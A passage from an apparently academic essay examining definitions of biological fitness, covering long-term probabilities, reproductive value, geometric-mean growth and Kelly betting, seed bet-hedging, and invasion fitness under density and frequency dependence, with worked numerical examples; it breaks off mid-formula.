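Brandon accepted that the expected number of offspring was not always the right measure, but his objection that selection has no foresight led him to reject long-term replacements. Sober answered it with the example of the two babies. Abrams (2009), in *The Unity of Fitness*, makes the point general by showing how to build long-term probabilities out of short-term ones. Start with a population in some state i, such as three members of type A and two of type B. Each possible state j in the next generation has some probability, which depends on how many offspring the present members leave. The probability of being in state k after two generations is then

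Pr₂(k | i) = Σⱼ Pr₁(k | j) × Pr₁(j | i).

In words, we multiply the probabilities of the two steps for each state that the population could pass through, then add up the results. We can repeat the calculation for later generations. For example, members of the steady type from the previous section leave no offspring with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4, so a line with one founder is extinct after two generations with probability 1/4 + (3/4) × (1/4)², or about 30%. The calculation uses only the probabilities for a single generation, in line with Abrams's slogan that fitness is "defined globally but acts locally".

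This answers Brandon, provided that the description of each state includes everything that affects later reproduction. Offspring numbers alone aren't enough. A grandchildless fly and a normal fly have the same probability of leaving any given number of offspring, so to tell their futures apart, the description must also record that the grandchildless fly's offspring are sterile. For the worms without telomerase, it must record the length of the chromosome ends.

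Abrams recognises this difficulty, which other philosophers had raised using the examples of parental care and the ways organisms alter their surroundings. He addresses it by starting from the probabilities of many kinds of event in an organism's life, such as having offspring of a certain type in a certain place or helping them. This works in principle, although he admits that biologists will often be unable to discover these probabilities with any precision.

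Brandon's objection does usefully warn that a trait may die out before its long-term advantage begins. Sober discusses a graph in which animals with trait A leave more offspring than those with trait B until a certain date, then fewer, and finally none. He says that A is fitter in the short term and B in the long term, and that these claims are consistent. But suppose that a habitat holds 1,000 animals, starting with 500 of each type, and that those with A leave twice as many offspring as those with B in each of the first ten generations. B's share should fall to about one in a thousand, which is a single animal, so B may well be extinct by the time it would have the advantage. A correct long-term probability includes this risk because it is calculated by following the whole population step by step. Calculating B's prospects as if it lived alone would miss the risk.

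### Who chooses the horizon?

If long-term and short-term fitness both make sense, we need to know which to use. Sober thinks biologists often don't have to choose, because different measures suit different problems. Abrams defines fitness relative to a chosen interval. Type A is fitter than type B over that interval if A is more likely than B to have increased its frequency by the larger proportion when the interval ends. A type might be fitter than another over fifty years but less fit over five hundred, for instance because it uses up a resource it needs.

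He also argues against very long intervals. If fitness were the probability of surviving for Thoday's hundred million years, and the whole population died out sooner, every type would have had a fitness of zero. We would have to say that natural selection had never acted on the population, even if one type had replaced another before the extinction.

Pence and Ramsey agree that short-term measures are useful, but treat them as approximations to a growth rate over an infinite horizon. They want a definition that applies to every case of natural selection, and any finite horizon leaves out some possible delayed effect.

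Sober and Abrams have the better case when the aim is to explain evolution. A biologist who asks why a trait spread over a particular fifty years already has a horizon, and what would have happened a million years later is irrelevant. Their answer is less helpful for choosing an objective. The designer of a waste store can base the horizon on how long the waste stays dangerous, but an agent told only to maximize its fitness has no other purpose that would determine one. Someone has to choose a horizon for it, unless there is a score that is the same for every sufficiently distant date.

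### Reproductive value

Fisher's reproductive value sometimes provides such a score. It is the relative contribution that an individual in a given state makes to the distant future population. Once we know this value for each kind of survivor, we can judge a present action by its effects one step ahead.

Consider an asexual animal with two adult ages. At each step, a young adult produces one newborn, then has a 0.5 probability of surviving to become an old adult. An old adult produces four newborns and dies. Newborns are young adults by the next step. A population of 80 young and 20 old adults becomes 160 young (80 + 80) and 40 old adults one step later, so it doubles and its proportions stay the same.

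The following table compares the expected number of living adults in a line that starts with one young adult and a line that starts with one old adult.

| Steps ahead | From one young adult | From one old adult | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 14 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 26 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 26.5 | 54 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 53.5 | 106 | 1.98 |

The ratio depends on the horizon at first but settles at 2, so if we give a young adult a value of 1, an old adult has a value of 2 for any distant date.

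We can find these values without following the lines at all. An animal's value is the total value of what it leaves at the next step, divided by the growth factor of the population, because a descendant that arrives later makes up a smaller share of a larger population. Writing v for value,

v(young) = [1 × v(young) + 0.5 × v(old)] / 2

v(old) = [4 × v(young)] / 2.

Both equations hold when v(old) is twice v(young).

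Suppose that a young adult could breed harder, which would give it 0.3 more offspring on average but reduce its chance of survival by 0.1. The extra offspring add 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the reduced survival subtracts 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The net gain is 0.1, so selection favours the change. A population in which every young adult breeds harder grows by a factor of about 2.07 per step rather than 2.

Lifetime reproductive success is higher with the opposite choice, breeding normally. A young adult that breeds normally can expect 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 offspring over the rest of its life, while one that breeds harder can expect 1.3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.9. Breeding harder produces slightly fewer offspring but more of them early, which outweighs the loss when the population is doubling.

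The better choice changes if the population isn't growing. Suppose crowding kills two newborns in three, so numbers stay constant. An old adult then has only 4/3 the reproductive value of a young one. Breeding harder adds 0.1 surviving offspring but loses the equivalent of 0.1 × 4/3, or about 0.13, so it is no longer the better choice. The animals' bodies and options are the same in both cases, so an agent that used reproductive value as its objective would have to know what was happening to the population around it.

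Pence and Ramsey object to a related attempt to defend short-term fitness by counting offspring but giving less weight to those with poor prospects. They argue that the weights are fitness values, so the proposal defines fitness in terms of fitness. They also say that setting the weights still requires looking many generations ahead, since an infertile offspring gets no weight only because it will leave no grandchildren.

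The second point is right, since reproductive value is explicitly a long-term measure. The circularity in the first point is less serious than it sounds. The two equations above also define each value in terms of the others, but we can solve them together, just as we can find two people's ages from two facts about how the ages are related. Circularity would be a problem only if the equations had no solution or did not determine the ratio between the values.

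Reproductive value handles the grandchildless fly correctly, because it gives the fly's sterile offspring a value of zero. It is less informative about the worms without telomerase. Their lines always end, so every worm has a reproductive value of zero, whether it is nine generations from sterility or one. An agent that expected its line to end could not use reproductive value to make the line last longer.

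### Working back from an end date

An animal's prospects usually depend on more than its age. For a small bird in winter, they may also depend on its fat reserves and on whether it feeds in a safe place or a richer one where hawks hunt. Since the 1980s, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston have studied such choices with dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by working backward from the last one.

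The method begins with an end date T and a score for each state in which the animal might be on that date. For the step before T, we work out which action gives the highest expected score from each state, and record that score. We then use the recorded scores to find the best actions one step earlier, and continue back to the present. If V(x, t) is the best expected score from state x at time t, the rule when an action may produce descendants as well as survivors is

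V(x, t) = maximum over actions of the expected total of V(x′, t + 1),

where the total includes the animal itself, if it survives, and each of its offspring, and x′ stands for the state of each.

The two-age animal shows what happens to the influence of the end date. At each step, a young adult can breed normally, producing one offspring and surviving with probability 0.5, or breed harder, producing 1.3 offspring and surviving with probability 0.4. We can score the final population by counting all living adults equally or by counting only old adults.

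| Steps left | Best action if all adults count | Best action if only old adults count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breed harder | Breed normally |
| 2 | Breed harder | Breed harder |
| 3 | Breed harder | Breed normally |
| 4 | Breed harder | Breed harder |
| 5 or more | Breed harder | Breed harder |

Near the end, the two scores can lead to different actions. With one step left, newborns add nothing to a score that counts only old adults, so the young adult should protect its own survival. With four or more steps left, the best action is the same under both scores. An animal with a hundred steps left can therefore act correctly now without knowing the exact end date or which of the two scores will apply.

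McNamara and Houston found that in a wide class of models, far enough from the end, the best action depends on the animal's state and not on the date, and the scores of different states approach fixed ratios, which are their reproductive values. The choice of horizon then doesn't matter, provided it is long enough.

The result assumes that the same actions have the same consequences at every step. Suppose a drought is certain to kill every newborn next year. A young adult should then breed normally this year, because extra offspring would be wasted, and breed harder again afterwards, so the best action once again depends on the date. Regular seasons are easy to handle, since we can include the time of year in the animal's state. Unpredictable good and bad years are harder, because they affect all members of a type together and so require a different rule for combining outcomes. The method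 also needs changes when the results of an action depend on what other animals do.

Another condition is that a lineage's starting state doesn't permanently fix its future. If some animals could only produce their own kind, and the kinds grew at different rates, the ratio between their numbers would keep increasing instead of approaching a fixed value.

### Sparrows

Field biologists with a family tree that covers many generations can check how well short-term counts predict later success. For a bird, for example, they can add up each living descendant's chance of carrying a given gene copy from that bird. The total is the expected number of such copies in the population. When it stops changing much from year to year, it is an estimate of the bird's reproductive value.

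In 2019, Reid and colleagues estimated the expected long-term genetic contributions of individual song sparrows on Mandarte Island, British Columbia, where researchers had followed the whole population for decades. These contributions stabilized within about twenty years, or roughly eight generations. Ordinary measures of individual fitness, including lifespan and lifetime reproductive success, typically explained less than half of the variation in the birds' long-term contributions.

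Alif and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 on house sparrows on Lundy, an island off south-west England, using twenty years of observations and a nearly complete genetic family tree. They counted offspring as eggs, as hatchlings, as fledglings and as recruits, meaning young birds that had survived to join the breeding population. Only the counts of recruits predicted reproductive value, and only moderately well. A bird's success in its first year of breeding age was about as informative as its lifetime success.

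We should expect the advantage of counting recruits if offspring in different states have different values. An egg may be eaten or fail to hatch, whereas a recruit has already survived those dangers. A biologist who counts recruits is still counting one generation, but at a later stage of life.

The expected number of recruits may still be a good objective, even though the predictions were weak. Both studies measured what happened to particular families, which depends heavily on luck. Two equally capable birds may each raise four recruits, after which one family dies in a storm. No measure available to the parents could have predicted the difference. To show that the objective is poor, one would need to find a behaviour that regularly produces more recruits but fewer distant descendants.

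### Bacteria that started behind

Experiments with bacteria can separate luck from consistent differences, because researchers can freeze a population, then revive it and let it evolve again. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* began in 1988 with twelve populations that grow in flasks on a limited supply of sugar. They go through six to seven generations a day, and the researchers regularly freeze samples.

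Woods and colleagues (2011) revived four clones from one population's sample at generation 500, about 75 days into the experiment. All four carried beneficial mutations. Two belonged to a lineage that later took over the population, and the other two belonged to lineages that died out. When the clones competed, the two whose lineages later died out were significantly fitter than the two whose lineage took over.

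To test whether the winners had just been lucky to acquire a good mutation first, the researchers started many new populations from the clones and let them evolve again. Populations descended from the eventual winners tended to improve more and to overtake those descended from the eventual losers. This seems to be partly because the losers' early mutations reduced the benefit of certain later ones.

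This is a real case of the pattern in Sober's graph, in which the type with better long-term prospects has lower short-term fitness. Such a type may have little time to catch up. If a type starts as half of a population and leaves 5% fewer offspring than its rival each generation, it will make up less than 1% after a hundred generations. The eventual winners had to acquire further mutations before their competitors eliminated them, and they could do so partly because the flasks held many millions of cells in which mutations could arise.

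Reproductive values calculated from the birth and death rates at generation 500 would have been higher for the losers. Those calculations assume that descendants have the same abilities as their ancestors, apart from differences in age or condition, but the winners succeeded because their descendants' abilities changed. The calculations could in principle include future mutations among the possible states, but only if one knew which mutations could occur and how they would affect each other. Woods and colleagues discovered the winners' advantage only by letting the bacteria evolve again many times.

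## Does the long-run growth rate define fitness in an uncertain environment?

When good and bad years affect every member of a type together, the expected number of descendants can be badly misleading. Sober takes an example from a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Cohen, in which a population has a 90% chance each year of growing by a factor of 1.1 and a 10% chance of shrinking to 0.3 of its size. The average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2% a year, even though the population is almost certain to die out.

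A typical decade has nine good years and one bad one, which together multiply the population by 1.1⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.71. This is equivalent to multiplying it by about 0.966 every year. At this rate, a million individuals fall to one in about 400 years.

The expected size rises because a few populations are very lucky. After a century, the expected size is 7.2 times the starting size, but a population with the typical ten bad years has shrunk to 3% of its starting size. About two-thirds of the expected size comes from the luckiest 0.8% of populations, which have three bad years or fewer.

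### Why the average logarithm matters

Let Aₜ be the factor by which a population grows in year t. After t years its size is

Nₜ = N₀ × A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₜ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by t gives

(1/t) ln(Nₜ/N₀) = (ln A₁ + ln A₂ + … + ln Aₜ)/t.

The right-hand side is an ordinary average. If the years are independent and have the same probabilities, the average converges to the expected value of ln A by the law of large numbers. This expected value is the long-run growth rate, and its exponential is the geometric mean fitness, a growth factor per generation. Compounding that factor gives the typical long-run size of a lineage. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny explain in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) that a population with a higher long-run growth rate will almost certainly outnumber one with a lower rate eventually, by an ever larger factor.

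This creates a counterexample to the definition of fitness as expected number of offspring. In one of Sober's cases, members of type A always leave two offspring each. In each generation, members of type B either all leave one offspring or all leave three, with equal probability. Both types average two, but B's geometric mean is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73. If fifty of the next hundred generations are good for B, A will outnumber it by about 1.8 million to one.

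Brandon responded to such cases by subtracting a correction that depends on the variance, but gave no general formula for it. Pence and Ramsey object that this replaces one definition with an endless family of definitions.

The right correction depends on whether chance affects all members of a type together or each one separately. Suppose each member of a third type separately has an even chance of one offspring or three. In a large population, about half will have one and half will have three, so the type roughly doubles every year. Gillespie calculated that in this case the amount to subtract from the mean number of offspring is roughly the variance divided by the population size. Sober describes Gillespie's example of a bird with ten eggs, whose nests each have a 10% chance of escaping predators. An average of one chick survives whether she puts all the eggs in one nest or splits them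 evenly between two. The variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two, so in a population of 1,000 her fitness is about 0.991 with one nest and 0.9955 with two. In a population of a million, the difference is negligible.

An agent that wanted to maximize its fitness would therefore need to know both its own odds of failing and whether others of its type would fail in the same years.

### Kelly's betting rule

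The same arithmetic applies to gamblers who reinvest their winnings. Suppose two horses race each other repeatedly, the favourite wins 60% of the time, and a winning bet on either horse pays back twice the stake. A gambler who always bets everything on the favourite multiplies her money by 1.2 per race on average, the highest average available, but she loses everything the first time the favourite loses.

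In 1956 Kelly proposed maximizing the long-run growth rate instead. If the gambler puts a share b of her money on the favourite and the rest on the other horse, the rate per race is

0.6 ln(2b) + 0.4 ln(2(1 − b)).

This is highest when 0.6/b = 0.4/(1 − b), so b = 0.6, and her bets match the horses' chances of winning. Her money then grows by about 2% per race in the long run. The odds add only a constant to the formula, so a gambler who stakes all her money should divide it the same way whatever the odds. Any other division reduces the growth rate by the relative entropy between the true probabilities and her bets, the same penalty that Blume and Easley found for traders with inaccurate beliefs.

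*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) describes two results that Breiman proved about Kelly's rule in 1961. If one gambler follows Kelly's rule and another follows any essentially different strategy, the ratio of the first gambler's money to the second's grows without limit, with probability one. Kelly's rule also minimizes the expected time to reach a very large sum.

### Seeds in wet and dry years

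Bet-hedging is the biological counterpart of dividing one's bets. Cohen proposed it in 1966 to explain why some seeds of annual plants stay in the soil without germinating.

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A germinated seed yields four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives either kind of year with probability 0.9. If a share g of the seeds germinates each year, a large seed population changes by these factors:

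wet year: 4g + 0.9(1 − g) = 0.9 + 3.1g

dry year: 0.9(1 − g).

The average factor, 0.9 + 1.1g, is highest when every seed germinates (g = 1). The long-run growth rate is half the sum of the two factors' logarithms. It is highest when 3.1/(0.9 + 3.1g) = 1/(1 − g), which gives g = 2.2/6.2, so about 35% of seeds germinate.

| Share germinating | Average yearly factor | Long-run yearly factor | 1,000 seeds after 10 wet and 10 dry years |
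|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 120 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.046 | 2,500 |
| 35% | 1.285 | 1.078 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.05 | 2,700 |
| 80% | 1.78 | 0.78 | 7 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

If 80% of seeds germinate each year, the expected number of seeds after twenty years is about 100 million, but ten wet and ten dry years leave only seven seeds. A type whose seeds always germinate dies out in the first dry year, and a type whose seeds never germinate shrinks by 10% a year. A type that mixes the two behaviours grows if between about 11% and 60% of its seeds germinate each year.

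The best share of seeds to germinate is 35%, lower than the 50% chance of a wet year, because dormant seeds survive in wet years too. Kelly's rule of matching bets to probabilities applies directly only when each option yields a return in just one kind of year.

If each seed's patch of ground had dry years independently of the others, half the patches would be wet every year. A large population would then double each year if every seed germinated, and full germination would be best. A single seed faces the same odds in both cases, but the best strategy is different.

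*Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (Rivoire, 2015) defines the value of information as the increase it allows in the best achievable growth rate. If the seeds had a perfect cue to the coming weather, all could germinate in wet years and stay dormant in dry ones. The long-run factor would rise from 1.078 to √(4 × 0.9), or about 1.90.

Some bacteria seem to hedge in a similar way. When an antibiotic kills most of a genetically identical population, a few dormant cells survive and later start growing again. In a model by Lacoste and colleagues, active cells double when there is no antibiotic and die when there is, while dormant cells survive unchanged. If the antibiotic appears at random in one period out of ten, the best share of dormant cells is 20%. They note that some cells are already dormant before treatment begins, which suggests hedging rather than a response to the drug.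 Tal and Tran caution that bet-hedging is hard to identify in the wild, because varied behaviour can also come from genetic differences or a division of labour.

The comparison with gambling is also limited because a gambler sees her whole fortune and divides it, whereas no single seed or cell controls the population. Each one becomes dormant with some probability, and this produces the right proportions of dormant and active individuals.

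### Pence and Ramsey's formula

Pence and Ramsey use the long-run growth rate to define the fitness of an individual. They consider every line of descendants that an organism might leave, with its probability, and define

F = exp( lim (1/t) E[ln N(t)] ),

where N(t) is the number of descendants alive at time t, E is the average over all the possible lines, and the limit is for t going to infinity.

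The formula was already known, because the logarithm of F equals a measure called a, which Tuljapurkar had developed for populations in randomly varying environments. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz used essentially the same quantity in 1992, as the limit of (ln N(T) − ln N(0))/T for large T. Cohen and Heyde had used Tuljapurkar's measure to accurately estimate the average growth rate of striped bass in the Potomac River.

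Pence and Ramsey also derive simpler measures from F. If nothing important happens after the first generation, F is approximately the geometric mean number of offspring. If the number of offspring also varies little, the geometric mean is close to the ordinary average. A common approximation to the geometric mean is the average minus the variance divided by twice the average. For the type with one or three offspring, this gives 1.75, close to the true 1.73. For Lewontin and Cohen's population, it gives 0.992 instead of 0.966, which understates the yearly decline by about three-quarters.

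F avoids the arbitrary end date in Thoday's measure and handles the timing of breeding correctly, but it leaves out any advantage that doesn't change the eventual growth rate. In the previous section's example of an animal with two adult ages, an old adult leaves twice as many distant descendants as a young one, yet F is 2 for both. An agent that cared only about F would be indifferent to losing 99% of its descendants tomorrow, as long as the rest kept multiplying at the same rate.

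### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the line never dies out, but one of Pence and Ramsey's own examples breaks this assumption. One organism and its descendants always leave exactly one offspring each, while another and its descendants each leave none or two, with equal probability. Pence and Ramsey call the first organism fitter because the second's line is bound to die out. The formula gives the same ranking, but only because any chance of dying childless makes F zero. Averaging only over the lines that survive doesn't help, because F is then 1 for both organisms, since the second organism's surviving lines grow too slowly to have a positive long-run growth rate.

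The treatment of extinct lines can reverse a ranking. The steady type above averages 1.5 offspring, and its line survives with probability 2/3. The risky type averages 2, and its line survives with probability about 0.17. If we ignore extinct lines, F is 1.5 for the steady type and 2 for the risky one. If we count an extinct line as having one member, F is 1.5 to the power 2/3, or 1.31, for the steady type and only 1.12 for the risky one. Someone has to choose between these rules, and the growth rate provides no basis for the choice.

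The environment must also be stationary, meaning that the probabilities of good and bad years don't drift over time. If the climate became drier and only 40% of years were wet, the best germination share would fall from 35% to about 23%, and even at that share the seeds would decline by about 3% a year. In a climate that keeps changing, the average may never settle. If wet and dry spells alternated and each lasted ten times as long as the one before, the share of wet years so far would keep swinging between about 9% and 91%.

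The formula also leaves out density dependence, the effect of crowding on survival and reproduction. In a habitat that can hold at most 10,000 plants, ln N(t) can never exceed about 9.2, so dividing it by t gives a value that approaches zero as t grows. Every type that persists there therefore has F = 1, whether it has 9,000 plants or ten. For this reason, biologists often use invasion fitness, which measures how fast a rare type increases in number among the residents.

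The formula also does not cover chaotic populations, in which crowding makes numbers swing so erratically that a tiny difference in starting size leads to very different sizes later. Pence and Ramsey cite published mathematical work that extends the growth rate to chaotic and crowded populations, but they concede that their own formula is not yet the fully general definition of fitness they set out to find.

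Rivoire is more cautious about how generally the growth rate defines fitness. He uses it for individuals that don't interact, in a stationary environment, and only if the population escapes extinction. He notes that outside such models there may be no fitness function that predicts which of two competing strategies will win, because the outcome may depend on chance.

### Shorter horizons and rivals

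Even when every assumption holds, chance fluctuations may hide the long-run growth rate for a long time. Lacoste and colleagues estimate that these fluctuations outweigh steady growth over periods much shorter than (σ/Λ)², where Λ is the long-run growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of population size. For a seed population with the best germination share, (σ/Λ)² is about 68 years. After twenty years, such a population still has a 25% chance of being smaller than when it started.

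Over a short period, a strategy with a lower growth rate may also be more likely to come out ahead. In the two-horse example, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule puts 60% on the favourite, while a rival might put 61% on it. If they start with equal money, the rival is ahead with probability 60% after one race, 65% after three, and only 34% after five. In the shortest contests, the rival usually wins by a tiny margin, but when it loses, the margin is somewhat larger.

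Tal and Tran show more generally that the strategy most likely to beat a given opponent depends on the opponent and on how long the contest lasts. In a single race against a gambler who puts 70% of their money on the favourite, a gambler who puts 71% on it comes out ahead 60% of the time, while one who follows Kelly's rule does so 40% of the time. They suggest that strategies in an evolving population could therefore keep replacing one another.

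Letting lineages start at random sizes recovers Kelly's rule. If each gambler's starting money is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 200 dollars, a small advantage in a race rarely decides who finishes ahead. Someone who bets everything on the favourite would beat a Kelly gambler in 60% of single races if both started with the same amount, but in only 42% if their starting amounts were random.

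The proof compares the factors by which two gamblers multiply their money. If a rival puts a share b on the favourite, the expected ratio of the rival's factor to the Kelly gambler's is

0.6 × (b/0.6) + 0.4 × ((1 − b)/0.4) = b + (1 − b) = 1.

The expected ratio is still 1 after any number of independent races. With random starting amounts of this kind, the rival's chance of finishing ahead is at most half the expected ratio, or 50%. If both gamblers follow Kelly's rule, neither can improve their chances by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Tal and Tran prove that it is the only one for any horizon, and extend the result to lineages whose types can survive in more than one environment. They obtain the same equilibrium when the winner is the first lineage to reach a target size.

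This result is strong for short horizons, but it depends heavily on the random starting sizes. If both lineages begin with a single mutant, they start at the same size, and the rival with a slightly different strategy can again have the better chance over a few generations.

The equilibrium also depends on neither lineage dying out. Tal and Tran use simulations to study what happens when a lineage counts as extinct below a threshold size. The growth-optimal strategy remains the equilibrium if the threshold is low enough to make extinction rare. With higher thresholds, the equilibrium may shift, disappear or be replaced by several equilibria. One simulation over sixty generations produced a shifted equilibrium and two others in which the lineages used different strategies.

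Some gamblers bet less than Kelly's rule recommends to reduce the danger of large losses. Less frequent germination can similarly reduce the danger of a large fall in seed numbers. If 25% of seeds germinate instead of 35%, the long-run growth factor falls only from 1.078 to 1.063, while the chance that numbers ever fall to a hundredth of their starting level drops from about 15% to about 6%. For a lineage with few seeds, the lower risk is a good reason to favor slower growth, so the growth rate alone is a poor objective.

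### Changes that cannot be undone

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, argue that no single number can serve as a general measure of long-term fitness. Their main argument uses a game with two biased coins, one that almost always lands heads and one that almost always lands tails. A player scores a point for each head, and a die determines which coin to toss. The average score settles at one half if the player rolls the die before every toss, or if the player keeps the same coin until the die shows a six and then switches. But if the player rolls only once, at the start, the average settles near one or near zero, and one half is a bad forecast in either case.

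The coins stand for forests, and the players for peppered moths that birds catch more easily when they don't match the bark. Suppose light moths increase by 10% a year on light trees and decrease by 10% a year on dark ones. If a nearby factory opens and closes at random, so that the trees are dark in half of all years, the long-run annual growth factor is √(1.1 × 0.9), or about 0.995, and the moths slowly decline. Now suppose instead that the factory will either open tomorrow and darken the forest forever or never open, with equal probability. Pence and Ramsey's formula still gives 0.995, although the moths will either flourish or quickly disappear.

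One could try to avoid this by measuring growth over a period so long that even the factory's opening is reversible. Doulcier and colleagues reply that, over such a period, light moths will have dark descendants through mutation and dark moths will have light ones. The two lines' growth rates then converge, and the difference in fitness disappears. Similarly, comparing mammals with cyanobacteria would require a period long enough to reverse even the changes that cyanobacteria made to the atmosphere, and the starting organism would then make no difference to the long-run growth rate.

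The argument about mutation is weaker than it looks, because lines with equal growth rates can still differ greatly in size. Suppose the forest stays light, light moths leave 1.2 offspring on average and dark moths leave 1, and 1% of offspring have the other colour. A line started by either kind of moth ends up growing by about 18.9% a generation, but in the long run the light moth's line will be about 20 times as large as the dark moth's. This ratio is the light moth's reproductive value relative to the dark one's, and it measures a long-run difference that the growth rates don't show.

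Irreversible change is a harder problem. Pence and Ramsey could answer that F describes a propensity and isn't meant to forecast what will happen. When the future may go one of two ways, F can still rank the options in advance, which is all an objective needs to do.

But the usual reason for trusting the ranking no longer applies. Suppose type X will grow by 1% a year whether or not the factory opens, while type Y will grow by 5% a year in one case and shrink by 2% a year in the other, with equal probability. F is 1.01 for X and about 1.014 for Y, so Y ranks higher. If the conditions varied randomly from year to year, Y would almost certainly outgrow X eventually. But if the factory's opening is decided permanently, Y has a 50% chance of dying out while X keeps growing, with no good years to offset the bad ones.

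The growth rate is therefore best defended as a good measure of fitness only over periods in which the same environments keep recurring and mutation hasn't yet blurred the differences between types. Doulcier and colleagues largely accept this limited defence. For longer periods, an agent could calculate a growth rate for each irreversible future and weight these futures by their probabilities. It would still have to decide how much extra growth in one future makes up for extinction in another, and the law of large numbers doesn't determine this for an event that happens only once.

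## Is anything maximized when success depends on what others do?

The growth rates in the previous section describe lineages whose good and bad years depend on outside factors such as weather. But much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms, and its own descendants change that environment as they multiply. A type's success therefore also depends on crowding (density dependence) and on how common it and its rivals are (frequency dependence). In Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, for example, extra sons are an advantage only while males are scarce.

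### Invasion fitness

Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, consider a few mutants of type Y entering a population of type X that has settled into a long-run pattern, such as steady numbers, regular cycles or chaotic swings. The invasion fitness of Y among X residents is the long-run growth rate Y would have if it stayed so rare that the residents alone set the environment. If this rate is positive, the mutants can spread, although they may still die out by chance while there are only a few of them. If it is negative, they disappear.

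The residents' own invasion fitness is always zero, since they neither die out nor grow without limit. A successful mutant's invasion fitness therefore falls from, say, 0.05 when it first appears to zero once it has replaced the residents. A thousand such replacements could occur without any lasting rise in invasion fitness.

Invasion fitness compares a mutant with one particular population, so it may not give a single ranking of all types. Type A may do better than type B in a population of type C but worse in a population of type D. Metz and colleagues conclude that there is "no general sense" in which evolution maximizes fitness. Doulcier and colleagues, who rejected any general numerical measure of long-term fitness, recommend studying evolution as a series of invasions instead.

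An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no available mutant can invade once everyone uses it. It still maximizes invasion fitness among the available strategies, but only in the environment it creates. Evolution may also fail to reach it, because gradual change can lead away from a strategy that would resist every mutant once established.

An agent that used invasion fitness as its objective would rank each option by how well that option would do if almost nobody else chose it. The definition of invasion fitness also assumes large populations in which individuals don't repeatedly meet the same few others, so it leaves out interactions among relatives.

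### Two kinds of crowding

Suppose that early breeders leave two offspring at age one and then die, while late breeders leave three at age two and then die. On empty ground, early breeders double every year. Late breeders triple every two years, a factor of about 1.73 a year. The late breeders therefore have higher lifetime reproductive success but a lower growth rate.

If crowding kills the same proportion of all newborns and harms nobody older, late breeders replace early breeders. Early breeders have 2 newborns each, so their population grows until half of all newborns die and each adult leaves one survivor. A late-breeding mutant, which has 3 newborns, then leaves 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 survivors and spreads. In a population of late breeders, two-thirds of newborns die, so an early-breeding mutant leaves only 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 survivors.

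If crowding instead adds the same risk of death every year at every age, the early breeders win. Their population grows until half of all animals die each year. Late breeders must survive two such years before they breed, so a late-breeding mutant leaves 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 successors. In a population of late breeders, yearly survival settles at about 57.7%, so an early-breeding mutant leaves 2 × 0.577, or about 1.15 successors.

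*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives the general rule behind these results. When crowding only adds the same amount to every individual's death rate, evolution maximizes the growth rate in uncrowded conditions. When crowding and the evolving trait affect separate stages of life, evolution maximizes lifetime reproductive success.

A biologist who watched the animals colonize an empty habitat might still misjudge which type will win. Even if crowding kills only newborns, early breeders multiply faster than late breeders as long as more than three-quarters of newborns survive. The late breeders catch up only when the habitat is nearly full.

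Both kinds of crowding may occur together. For example, early breeders might mainly crowd the places where newborns shelter, while late breeders, which spend longer growing, mainly eat the food that animals of every age need.

| | Newborns that survive the first crowding | Animals that survive each year | Successors per early breeder | Successors per late breeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early breeders common | 62.5% | 80% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
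| Late breeders common | 92.6% | 60% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Each type spreads when it is rare, so the two coexist and neither is fitter overall. If each type instead created the conditions that suited it best, whichever arrived first would keep the other out.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Three types can invade one another in a cycle. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males look like females and slip into orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates against yellow males. Sinervo and Lively (1996) found that each type, when rare, could invade one of the others, and that the three types became more and less common in turn over six years.

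No single score can represent this cycle. Orange would need a higher score than blue, yellow a higher score than orange, and blue a higher score than yellow, so blue's score would have to be higher than itself. Better measurements or more years of data on the lizards would not remove this contradiction.

Some strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* form a similar circle. One strain makes colicin, a toxin that kills sensitive cells. A resistant strain outgrows the toxin producers because making the toxin slows their growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth. Kerr and colleagues (2002) grew all three together. On plates, where cells competed mainly with their neighbours, the three strains persisted. In shaken flasks, the producers eliminated the sensitive cells, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers.

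The resistant strain won in the flask, but sensitive cells would have outgrown it if any had been left, so the result doesn't show that it was the best of the three. An agent choosing among these strategies would need to know which rivals were present and how they mixed.

### When a single score exists

Evolution sometimes maximizes something. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, define an optimization principle as a score for types that predicts the outcome of evolution whichever types are available. Without the last condition, anyone could work out the outcome by other means and then invent a score that is highest at that outcome, which would explain nothing.

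Gyllenberg and Service (2012) proved in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle* that, under mild mathematical conditions, only a cycle or a pair of types that keep each other out can rule out such a score. "Cycle" here also includes some ties and pairs of types that can each invade the other. A single cycle is enough, so no score works for the three types of lizard.

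Metz, Mylius and Diekmann approached the question through the environment. They showed that an optimization principle exists exactly when one can find a score ψ for types and a score φ for environments such that

a type X can grow in environment E whenever ψ(X) + φ(E) is greater than zero,

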